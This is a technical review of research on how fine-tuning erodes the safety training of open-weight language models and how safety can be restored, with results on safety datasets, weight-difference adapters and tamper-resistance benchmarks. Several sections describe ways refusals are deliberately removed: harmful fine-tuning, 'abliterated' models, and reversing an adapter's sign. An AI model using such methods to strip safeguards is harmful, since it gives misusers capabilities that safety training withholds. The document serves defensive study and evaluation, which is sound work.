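A single test can mislead about how much safety a model has lost. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal amounts of Alpaca or Dolly data. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With some extra runs, this produced 150 versions to test on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests.

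Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, but the scores varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model answered 73 or 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. One model rebuked the user for a racist request in one test and wrote racist abuse in another. A team comparing two defences with one run each could easily mistake a difference of this size for a real improvement.

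The absolute scores need some caution because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to their base versions, which would have had little safety training to lose. The evidence on variation is useful whichever versions were tested. Cao and colleagues found similar variation in instruct models, with repeated runs on the same model and data differing by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

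In the extra runs, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model wrote. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage, so the harm seems to come mainly from the unfamiliar content or style of the datasets' original answers rather than from the training process itself.

### Losses during the developer's own training

Safety can also decline before a model is released. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0 per cent for the base model to 3.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and was 3.9 per cent after preference training and reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, another collection of harmful requests, it fell from 35.4 to 4.8 per cent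 and then rose to 9.8 per cent.

The rise on SORRY-Bench is about four more unsafe answers, which could be due to chance. The rise on AILuminate is about 60 more unsafe answers out of 1,200, which is much less likely to be due to chance. A developer who adds safety examples only to the supervised stage should therefore test the model again after every later stage.

Latif and colleagues also tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that other developers had made from a Qwen2.5 model. They used only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. In each round, their method makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, and another model scores the copies' answers. The method then updates the weights θ:

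θ_new = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ_start)

Here g is the direction that improved the scores, α is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the update pulls the weights back towards their starting values. A safety instruction in the prompt helps the model produce good answers during training, and the team removes it for the test.

The repair reduced unsafe output from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent on 200 harmful prompts, with eight responses to each. The rate for the Qwen model that VibeThinker came from was 10.5 per cent, so the repair restored roughly the original level of safety. The repaired model solved one fewer of 200 maths problems. Without the pull towards the starting weights, unsafe output fell only to 13.8 per cent, which could be due to chance.

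This is a promising result from one training run on one model. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that this judge rates highly. The team had also checked earlier versions of the method on the same test prompts, and did not measure over-refusal. Writing thirty prompts takes little work, but the training required generating 90,000 responses.

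### Mixing safety examples into the task data

The main practical defence is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, so that the model learns the task and keeps its refusals in the same run. If a developer has n task examples and wants safety examples to make up a share r of the total, the number needed is

s = n × r / (1 − r)

A hospital with 9,000 examples from its clinical notes would need 1,000 safety examples for a share of 10 per cent.

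Even a smaller share of safety examples can help considerably. Hsiung and colleagues added examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* to make up 3 per cent of the task data. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all 7,774 original safety examples, this cut the rate of harmful responses from 30 to 3 per cent after fine-tuning on SAMSum. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate fell only from 32 to 22 per cent, so a share that works for one task may be too small for another.

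Safety examples can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its attack success rate from 6 to 75 per cent. In both model families they tested, ten safety examples were enough to reduce the rate to zero after this fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

These figures come from unusually destructive training. The Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 69 per cent to 55 after 100 examples and to 28 after 5,000, when guessing would give 25. Most developers would notice such a drop. With LoRA, the model kept its knowledge and lost its safety later, but still lost it. Its ASR was only 2 per cent after 100 examples but reached 45 per cent after 5,000.

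Removing suspicious examples from the task data is a weaker defence. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training data. After fine-tuning on these, the Llama model still had an attack success rate of 53 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a random selection.

Developers rarely publish their safety data, even when they publish a model's weights, so people who fine-tune the model usually can't mix in that data, which would be the obvious choice. This is the strongest practical argument for a shared dataset. A hospital has no safety data of its own and cannot get the developer's or change the model's pretraining, but it could add a free shared dataset to its training data.

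### Letting the model regenerate its safety data

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need the original data. The fine-tuner asks the instruct model to write requests about listed safety topics and then answer them. Filters remove requests that are repetitive, garbled or off topic. A guard model checks the answers, and the method rewrites unsafe ones instead of discarding them. The fine-tuner then mixes the resulting requests and answers into the task data.

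Fang and colleagues compared this with two public datasets, BeaverTails and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0. They fine-tuned four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five tasks, including maths and medical questions. Safety examples made up 10 per cent of the data. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on four safety tests. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original data is public.

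| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Original data | 0.6% | not available | not available | not available |
| Regenerated by the model | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, including Qwen2.5, for which Kumarage and colleagues had found the same. Aegis 2.0 made every model safer except OLMo 2, which was already very safe. The regenerated data made all four safer and had little effect on accuracy in most of the tasks.

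Rewriting the unsafe answers accounted for most of Llama 3's improvement. When they were deleted, 5.0 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 0.6 per cent when they were rewritten. Some of this improvement may be over-refusal. In the paper's example of an unsafe answer, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many developers would want a model to do. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not refusals of harmless requests.

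More safety data sometimes gave worse results. On one jailbreak test, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.9 per cent of prompts when regenerated examples made up 10 per cent of its maths training data, but to 8.1 per cent when the share was 30 per cent. The team suggests that too much extra data adds noise. The supply of rewritten answers may also have run short, since fewer than a tenth of the model's original answers were unsafe.

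The comparison is weaker evidence against shared data than it seems. BeaverTails has answers from a weak 2023 model, and NVIDIA designed Aegis 2.0 for training guard models. OLMo 2's original safety data is a better example of what a shared dataset could contain, and it protected OLMo 2 almost as well as the regenerated data did. Fang and colleagues did not test it on the other three models. Doing so would be inexpensive and would help anyone deciding whether to fund a shared dataset.

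Regenerated data matches the model's style, which is consistent with Fraser and colleagues' finding that answers written by the model itself do less damage. But every fine-tuner has to generate and filter the data, and nobody else checks the result. The data also reflects the model's existing judgement except where the guard model catches a mistake. A shared dataset needs careful review only once and can include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Sharing reviewed prompts, rules and a grader instead of finished answers would combine the two approaches.

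### A checklist for fine-tuners

Before training:

- Test the original model on harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound harmful, and the intended task. Use the system prompt and sampling settings that users will have. A hospital should include harmful requests about medicines.
- Add enough safety examples to make up about 10 per cent of the training data, including some harmless requests that sound harmful. Use answers that the model has written under clear rules, or answers from a dataset that has worked on the same model family.
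- Vary the format of the task data, especially if most answers are lists. Use LoRA if it is good enough for the task.

After training:

- Repeat the same tests with the same grader. Generate several answers to each prompt and, if possible, train with three different seeds.
- Count missing and garbled answers separately from refusals. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 64 per cent of the AILuminate prompts, so counting the rest as safe would have made it look better than it was.
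- Read a sample of the answers, and the reasoning traces if there are any.

Signs that the model has lost safety:

- The ASR has risen by more than the difference between repeated runs. If only one run is available, a rise of five points is a good reason to do another.
- Answers to harmful requests now begin in the style of the task data, for example with a numbered list.
- Firm refusals have turned into warnings followed by some of the help requested.
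- In a team that compares many versions of one model, Cao and colleagues' probe shows harmful requests moving closer to harmless ones just before the answer begins. This check needs no generated answers, but its scores are not comparable between different models.

If any of these signs appear, developers can go back to an earlier saved version or train briefly on 10 to 50 more safety examples. They should then repeat all the tests, including the one for over-refusal.

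## Packaging safety as an adapter

Mixing safety examples into the task data means repeating the safety work every time someone fine-tunes a model. The alternative is to extract safe behaviour once, as a change to a model's weights, and add that change to each finished derivative. A hospital could download the change as a small file, add it to its fine-tuned model and test the result, without doing any safety training. The same file might repair a derivative whose creator never published the training data.

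### Safety as the difference between two models

The simplest way to get such a change is subtraction. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced a method called RESTA, which starts from a safe chat model and makes an unsafe copy by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. The difference between the two sets of weights is called the safety vector:

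δ = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

To repair a derivative, RESTA adds a fraction γ of this vector to its weights:

θ_repaired = θ_derivative + γδ

The team used γ = 0.5 throughout. To isolate safety, it deliberately made the chat model unsafe, which changes little except the model's refusals. Subtracting the base model from the chat model would also have captured what the chat model learned about following instructions.

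Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on everyday instructions in three languages, on code and on maths. When they trained all the weights, the share of harmful answers to their own 550 test questions rose from 2.2 to 22.2 per cent on average, and the safety vector brought it down to 4.7. When they fine-tuned with LoRA, the share rose to 33.6 per cent and the vector brought it down to 13.2. Average task scores fell by less than one point. The 100 questions used to make the vector came from the same 550, so a separate set of 196 questions is a fairer test. On that set, the vector cut the LoRA models' share of harmful answers from 18.2 to 5.9 per cent.

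However, a fixed vector doesn't suit every derivative. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested RESTA on three published derivatives of Llama 3 8B, for code, maths and medicine. RESTA cut the code model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 80.2 to 2.0 per cent and the maths model's from 47.1 to 4.2 per cent, but raised the medical model's from 8.3 to 23.3 per cent. It also lowered the maths model's accuracy from 59.7 to 44.3 per cent.

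Another early method corrects the derivative's own changes instead of adding a new one. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) takes the LoRA update that a fine-tuner has produced and, in selected layers, projects it onto directions associated with safety. This needs no training or data. On the maths derivative in the EnchTable tests, accuracy fell from 59.7 to 3.0 per cent and the unsafe rate rose to 57.6 per cent. That derivative had been trained on ten million examples, so the projection probably discarded much of what it had learned.

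EnchTable, Wu and colleagues' method, adjusts the safety vector to each derivative. It shrinks the vector to a tenth of the size of the derivative's change from the pretrained model, then weakens it further in layers where the vector and that change overlap. The unsafe rates fell to 4.6, 1.8 and 0.9 per cent. A version that changed only some of the weights left the medical model's accuracy intact. The team was comparing its own method with rivals, but the results at least show that the right strength varies between derivatives.

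### Why an adapter stays within one model family

An adapter for one model family normally won't work on another, even if the matrix shapes match. A model represents an idea such as "this request is harmful" as a direction in the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Training begins from random weights, so two models trained separately end up using different directions for the same idea. An adapter that makes Llama more likely to refuse would therefore have an unrelated effect on Qwen.

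*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The cosine between the two directions was about −0.05, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Several groups have tried to transfer weight changes between model families. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, run two models on the same inputs and record their activations, A and B. They find the rotation R that brings AR closest to B, then use R to transfer the weight change. This works even when one model's layers are wider than the other's. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of the weight matrices, so it needs no inputs. It reports successful transfers among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

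*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) adds together adapters trained on separate models for the same task and applies the sum unchanged to all of those models, which avoids translation. A publisher could then ship one file for several model families, but would first have to train an adapter on each. These are general methods for moving task skills, so an adapter for refusals would still need its own safety tests on every model that received it.

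For now, the practical way to package safety as an adapter is a library with one adapter for each model family. Such a library could still cover many models. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models from Hugging Face, and in principle four adapters would cover them all.

### A distilled adapter

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) builds an adapter for this kind of reuse. Like RESTA, it starts by breaking a copy of a safe model, here with 320 harmful examples. It then freezes the copy and trains a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of it, using 3,000 safety examples. The training pushes the combined model to give safe answers to harmful requests, match the safe model's next-token probabilities, and keep answering harmless requests. The adapter learns to undo the damage, so it should contain little besides safe behaviour.

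The next step discards the layers that contribute least. For each layer, the team measures the average size of the activations on harmful text (μ_h) and on harmless text (μ_b), and calculates a score:

c = max(0, μ_h − γμ_b)

The constant γ controls how much activity on harmless text lowers a layer's score. The method keeps the 70 per cent of layers with the highest scores, which is 22 layers in a 32-layer model. On Qwen2.5-7B, this worked better than keeping every layer, but discarding more layers made the model less safe.

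It is less clear which weights matter most. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces refusals mainly to the middle layers, and within them to the MLP weights, which process each token separately. SafeGene's adapter changes only attention weights, which move information between tokens. EnchTable lowered unsafe rates about equally well whether it changed only the MLP weights or only the attention weights.

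Finally, the method fits the adapter to a particular derivative by learning one number, α, for each remaining layer:

W_repaired = W_derivative + αBA

B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices for that layer, and they stay fixed. Each α starts at 1. Training adjusts it using 64 harmful prompts and 64 examples of the derivative's own task, with a penalty on (α − 1)² to keep it near 1. In the 32-layer example, fitting the adapter to a new derivative means learning 22 numbers.

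Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on 20 derivatives, which they made by fine-tuning five models on each of four tasks. Fine-tuning raised the average ASR from 32.21 to 39.91 per cent, and the adapter then cut it to 28.44 per cent. The table gives each model's average over the four tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
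| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |

The adapter can do more than restore the safety that fine-tuning removed. Fine-tuning had barely weakened GLM-4-9B's safety, yet the adapter halved its ASR. But the benefit varies widely. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative (a task called SST2), its ASR on BeaverTails prompts rose from 38.08 to 56.43 per cent, and the adapter lowered it to 34.85 per cent. On the same task, Llama-3-8B's ASR rose from 40.74 to 49.45 per cent, and the adapter lowered it only to 47.89 per cent, undoing less than a fifth of the increase.

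The models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Each task required only choosing a label, such as the topic of a news article or yes or no to a question about a passage. Average accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent, but one derivative's unexplained gain of almost six points offset an average loss of a quarter of a point among the other 19. Accuracy at choosing labels is also weak evidence of whether a model that writes clinical letters would get worse at writing them. The team did not measure over-refusal.

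The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the judge. The figures above come from a moderation model trained on BeaverTails, which rated 43 per cent of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B derivatives as harmful before the repair and 32 per cent afterwards. When the team had Qwen3.5-Flash judge 2,400 answers from the same derivatives, it marked 80 (3.3 per cent) as harmful before the repair and 11 (0.5 per cent) afterwards. The rate fell under both judges, but the moderation model's rates were more than ten times higher.

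The adapter works almost as well without the fitting step. With every α left at 1, the average BeaverTails ASR of the Qwen2.5-7B derivatives fell from 49.6 to 36.0 per cent. Learning the coefficients lowered it only slightly more, to 34.6. A user with no safety data could therefore load the adapter as it is and get most of the benefit.

SafeGene also beat three rival methods on both Qwen2.5 models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the ASR over two tests was 47.5 per cent before any repair, 40.6 per cent after Safe LoRA and 33.8 per cent after SafeGene. Safe LoRA barely reduced accuracy here, unlike on the maths derivative, probably because each derivative in this comparison had been trained on only 9,000 examples. The team published no such comparison for Llama-3-8B, the model on which SafeGene did worst.

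### What public derivatives have lost

Researchers usually test repairs on derivatives they have made themselves. Han and Takahashi instead audited derivatives that other people had published. Few of the publishers seem to have thought about safety. Han and Takahashi used a language model to check the descriptions of 1,298 derivatives, and it identified only 147 that mentioned any safety-related aim or measure.

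The audit tested 14 models: the instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, plus eight relatives of the Llama model and four of the Qwen model. It used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks to score each model out of 100 on refusing harmful requests (safety), refusing to help with cyberattacks (cyber), answering harmless requests that sound harmful (acceptance), and general ability. Higher is better on all four. Every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, so the audit doesn't show how a derivative behaves without one.

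On average, the eight Llama relatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruct model. The table lists each relative and the effect of the repair the pair then tried.

| Llama-3.2-1B relative | Safety points lost | Change in the mean of the four scores after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain base model | 17.5 | +6.1 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (conversation) | 14.2 | +6.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software functions) | 5.7 | +5.7 |
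| code-instruct (programming) | 3.1 | −2.0 |
| CyberXP_Agent (assessing cyber threats) | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| Abliterated (refusals removed on purpose) | 1.9 | +1.1 |
| APIGen-FC (calling software functions) | 1.1 | +4.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (step-by-step answers) | −6.2 | −1.8 |

Two models account for four-fifths of the total loss, and the other six lost an average of 1.25 points. One is the base model, which never had the instruct model's safety training and so could not have lost it. The other, Aegis-SFT-DPO, probably never had it either. In the layer compared, its weights differ from the instruct model's by 18.3 per cent, exactly as much as the base model's do. Code-instruct's weights differ by the same amount, while those of the remaining five models differ by less than 4 per cent. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct most likely started from the base model.

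The average loss of 4.9 points therefore comes mostly from missing safety work, and is weak evidence of how much safety people destroy by accident. Aegis-SFT-DPO is also a small test of shared data, because its maker trained it on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset. If it did start from the base model, that training made it only about three points safer. The Abliterated model's score is a reason to doubt the tests, because it was only 1.9 points below the original even though the model's maker had deliberately removed its refusals.

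The Qwen derivatives' mean safety score was 0.7 points higher than the instruct model's, although individual results ranged from a loss of 13.5 points for a programming model to a gain of 18.5 for a function-calling model. The derivatives' main fault was over-refusal. Their mean acceptance score fell by 20 points, from 46.4 to 26.3, so an adapter that strengthens refusals is the wrong remedy.

### Strengthening one direction

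The repair that Han and Takahashi propose, the Safety Direction Adapter, involves no training. They run about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts through the instruct model and record each layer's activations just before the answer begins. For each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. The adapter then changes two matrices W in that layer:

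W' = W + λv(vᵀW)

For an input x, the matrix normally outputs Wx, and vᵀWx is the part of that output along v. With λ = 0.2, the change makes this part a fifth larger. An output with nothing along v stays the same. The change has rank 1, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns the adapter stores only 8,192 numbers. Finding the directions for the small models takes one or two minutes on an older data-centre GPU. The user then adds the stored change to any derivative of the same model.

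The pair compared their adapter with RESTA and with SafetyLock, a method from *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024). SafetyLock also uses directions from the original model, but adds them to the activations while the model is running, without changing the weights. The table gives mean scores across the eight Llama-related models.

| | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General ability | Mean |
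|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Relatives, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With the Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

The new adapter raised safety by 8.5 points, to above the instruct model's score, and lowered acceptance by 2.1. RESTA raised safety by less but did not increase over-refusal, and the two methods tied on the overall mean. SafetyLock nearly halved the acceptance score. On the four Qwen derivatives, the new adapter raised safety by 3.5 points, cyber by 9.0 and general ability by 0.7, and lowered acceptance by 1.9.

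General ability is hard to judge from models this small. The instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 16.9 across two tests, although guessing would score 25 on one of them. A further check therefore covered four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B.

| Change after the repair | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General ability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B derivatives | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
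| Qwen3.5-27B derivatives | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The larger models gave up more in exchange for their extra safety, and the 27-billion-parameter ones ended up slightly worse overall. Size may not be the only reason, because these tests also used a λ of 0.4, double the earlier value. Too strong a change can ruin a model. Applying a single direction at full strength throughout Qwen3-1.7B's derivatives raised the safety score by 12.2 points and the cyber score by 26.8, but the acceptance score dropped to 4.6, meaning the models refused almost everything.

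The choice of harmless prompts also affects over-refusal. The standard adapter uses prompts from tests of over-refusal and general ability. Replacing them with ordinary Alpaca instructions turned a 4.8-point fall in Vikhr-Instruct's acceptance score into a 1.2-point rise, and a 4.2-point fall for one of the Qwen derivatives into a 4.5-point rise, though the Qwen model's safety gain shrank by three points. Only these two models were tested, and both had done poorly with the standard adapter.

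A user can't easily predict which derivatives will benefit. Aegis-SFT-DPO gained the most even though its refusal direction resembled the original model's the least of the eight (a cosine of 0.18), while Vikhr-Instruct got worse despite a cosine of 0.98. Each derivative therefore needs its own test before and after adding the adapter.

All these scores depend on unreliable judges. Three language models labelled every answer, and the majority label counted. All three agreed on 22.4 per cent of the answers, less than the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. When each judge is used alone, on most of the same Llama relatives, the 8.5-point safety gain becomes a gain of 12.1 points or a loss of 0.1, depending on the judge. For the Qwen derivatives, the single-judge results range from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 22. Han and Takahashi describe the sizes of their effects as directional evidence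 only, but it is uncertain whether the adapter raises or lowers safety. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the directions, which probably favours the adapter.

### Choosing between data and an adapter

The table compares a shared dataset with a shared adapter from the point of view of a group deciding which to publish.

| | Dataset | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
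| Cost to the publisher | writing and reviewing the examples once | examples or prompts, then extraction and testing for every model family |
| Cost to the user | a short training run, then tests | loading a file, then the same tests |
| Reach | any model the user can train | derivatives of one family |
| Reversibility | the user must have kept the earlier weights | the user removes the file |
| Ease of checking | people can read and edit the examples | people can only test the model's behaviour |

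An adapter saves the user the cost of training but not of testing, and testing a model costs more than training it on a thousand examples. It saves more for someone who has no training code or who updates a derivative model every week. The publisher has to pay for a new adapter for each generation of models, because the old one won't work, although the same text can be used to train both generations.

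The clearest advantage of an adapter is that it can be removed. A hospital whose model refuses questions about overdoses can take the adapter off to check whether it is the cause, then try it again at half strength. Users who want a single file can merge the adapter into the weights without slowing the model, and subtract it later if they have kept a copy. But anyone else can also remove the adapter, or reverse its sign to weaken refusals.

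A dataset is much easier to check than an adapter. A reviewer can read the examples about medicines and delete those that conflict with a hospital's work. Nobody can read an adapter this way or delete one unwanted refusal from it, so the user has to trust the publisher and test widely. None of the adapters above has a public record of independent tests on the kinds of derivative models that hospitals or law firms use.

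People who control the fine-tuning run may not need a repair. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that freezes the parts of the weights that respond most to harmful prompts and blocks updates that would change the model's behaviour on those prompts. After maths training with this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 3.6 per cent of test requests, compared with 14.4 per cent for the best earlier method, and was slightly more accurate. The method requires special training code and can't help someone who has downloaded a finished derivative.

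A group with limited money should publish the dataset first, because it works for more models and an adapter needs similar material anyway. It could then train adapters on the same examples for the two or three most widely modified model families. Each adapter should come with results on other people's derivatives, including at least one built on the plain base model, with separate scores for harmful and harmless requests.

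## Testing against deliberate removal

Shared safety training gives almost no protection against someone who has a model's weights and wants to remove its refusals. OpenAI showed this with gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights in August 2025. The company had used its latest safety methods to teach the model to refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training to comply cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact.

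The team also tested how dangerous the model could become by training it to do as well as possible at biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing. The retrained model was no better overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that it had not reached the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The model did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but the team had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison understates what they could do. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods but not the decision to release the weights.

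Such a test measures what a model can do once its refusals are gone, and developers rarely publish the results. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported results from a test done before release, although Thinking Machines Lab says it considered the same question for Inkling.

### How to measure tamper resistance

A tester has to know how harmful a model is after tampering, how useful it still is, and how much effort the tampering took. A tester who ignores usefulness can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. When Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked only for the highest harmfulness score they could get from Qwen3-8B in *TamperBench*, the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent. A model in that state may agree to help with a crime, but it probably can't help much.

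Effort is the hardest of these to measure. Researchers report it in training steps, tokens, computing time or money. A step is one update of the weights, usually based on several examples, so two runs with the same number of steps can use very different amounts of data. The number of attempts matters too, because an attacker can try many settings and keep the best result.

TamperBench, which its developers presented at the data-science conference KDD in August 2026, is the first attempt at a common test. It covers nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six use harmful data, and one alters the model's internal states while it is running. For each model and each kind of tampering, the team tried 40 settings and recorded

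H = the highest h(c) among settings c for which u(c) ≥ 0.9 × u₀

Here h(c) is the model's harmfulness after tampering with setting c, u(c) is its general-knowledge score afterwards, and u₀ is that score before tampering. If a model starts at 50 per cent, a result counts only if the model still scores at least 45 per cent. To get h, a grader scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. A vague answer therefore counts for less than it would in an attack success rate.

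### Results for 21 models

All 21 models in the main test scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. They came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful training averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker wouldn't have needed one particular method.

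Some of these models had few safeguards to remove. Mistral-7B-Instruct's harmfulness score was 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after, so most of its harmfulness came from a lack of safety work.

Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on how harmful models were after tampering. The post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up less harmful than their base versions. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The Llama 3 instruct models ended up slightly more harmful than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. These comparisons are the closest available evidence on how well a shared safety dataset would protect against an attacker, and they suggest it would help very little. The evidence is indirect, however, because post-training teaches a model much more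 than safety.

Larger models were no harder to tamper with. In a smaller experiment with 30 settings and only 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger Llama model may have scored higher because it gives more competent answers.

### Training models to resist

Several groups have tried to build models that go on refusing after harmful training. TAR, an influential early method, rehearses the attack. During safety training it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a number of steps, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still be safe after those steps. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general form of such methods as

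L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

Training tries to minimize L. L_align is small when the model with weights θ is both safe and useful. θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack. R penalizes whatever the defender doesn't want in the attacked model, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. In TAR, R is small if the attacked model still behaves safely.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences. Twelve of them, including TAR, try to make harmful training ineffective. The other three let the training work but try to make it ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All fifteen are designed for a limited attack, such as a short simulated run. The defender must set that limit before release, but the attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the weights.

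To see what happens when an attacker keeps training the model, the team applied six of the defences (not including TAR) to four chat models and trained each defended model on harmful examples at three speeds. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it had been at release, by an average of 0.37 on TamperBench's scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. One defence kept harmfulness low throughout training on one model, Zephyr-7B. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it became less capable, which is partly what a defender wants.

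TamperBench includes five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already trained to resist tampering. The undefended model's worst score was 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, but before any tampering the TAR version scored about 18 per cent on general knowledge, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The 10 per cent limit on lost ability does not count this loss, because it compares each model with itself before tampering. Assessing a claim of tamper resistance therefore also requires checking how the defence changed the model before the attack.

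Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings the original developers recommended. Four left average harmfulness under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Another two reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from around 40 per cent to less than 10, and harmfulness after tampering still averaged at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness after tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

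The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. With a defence called Booster tuned against this attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. On the Llama base model, Booster lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength harmful training, every tuned defence still ended at 0.82 or higher. The weak attack looks more like a company fine-tuning on records that happen to contain a few bad examples than like sabotage. Such defences may therefore be more useful against accidental loss of alignment, if they can avoid making the model less capable.

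Developers of defences have usually reported much better results than these. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. But outside testers also try conditions that the developers did not. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier review of TAR and one other defence, in which changing the random seed, the training data or the learning schedule was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

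Several hundred steps is a small obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A group that publishes safety data would therefore gain little protection against deliberate misuse by adding one of these methods, and would risk making the model worse for everyone else.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

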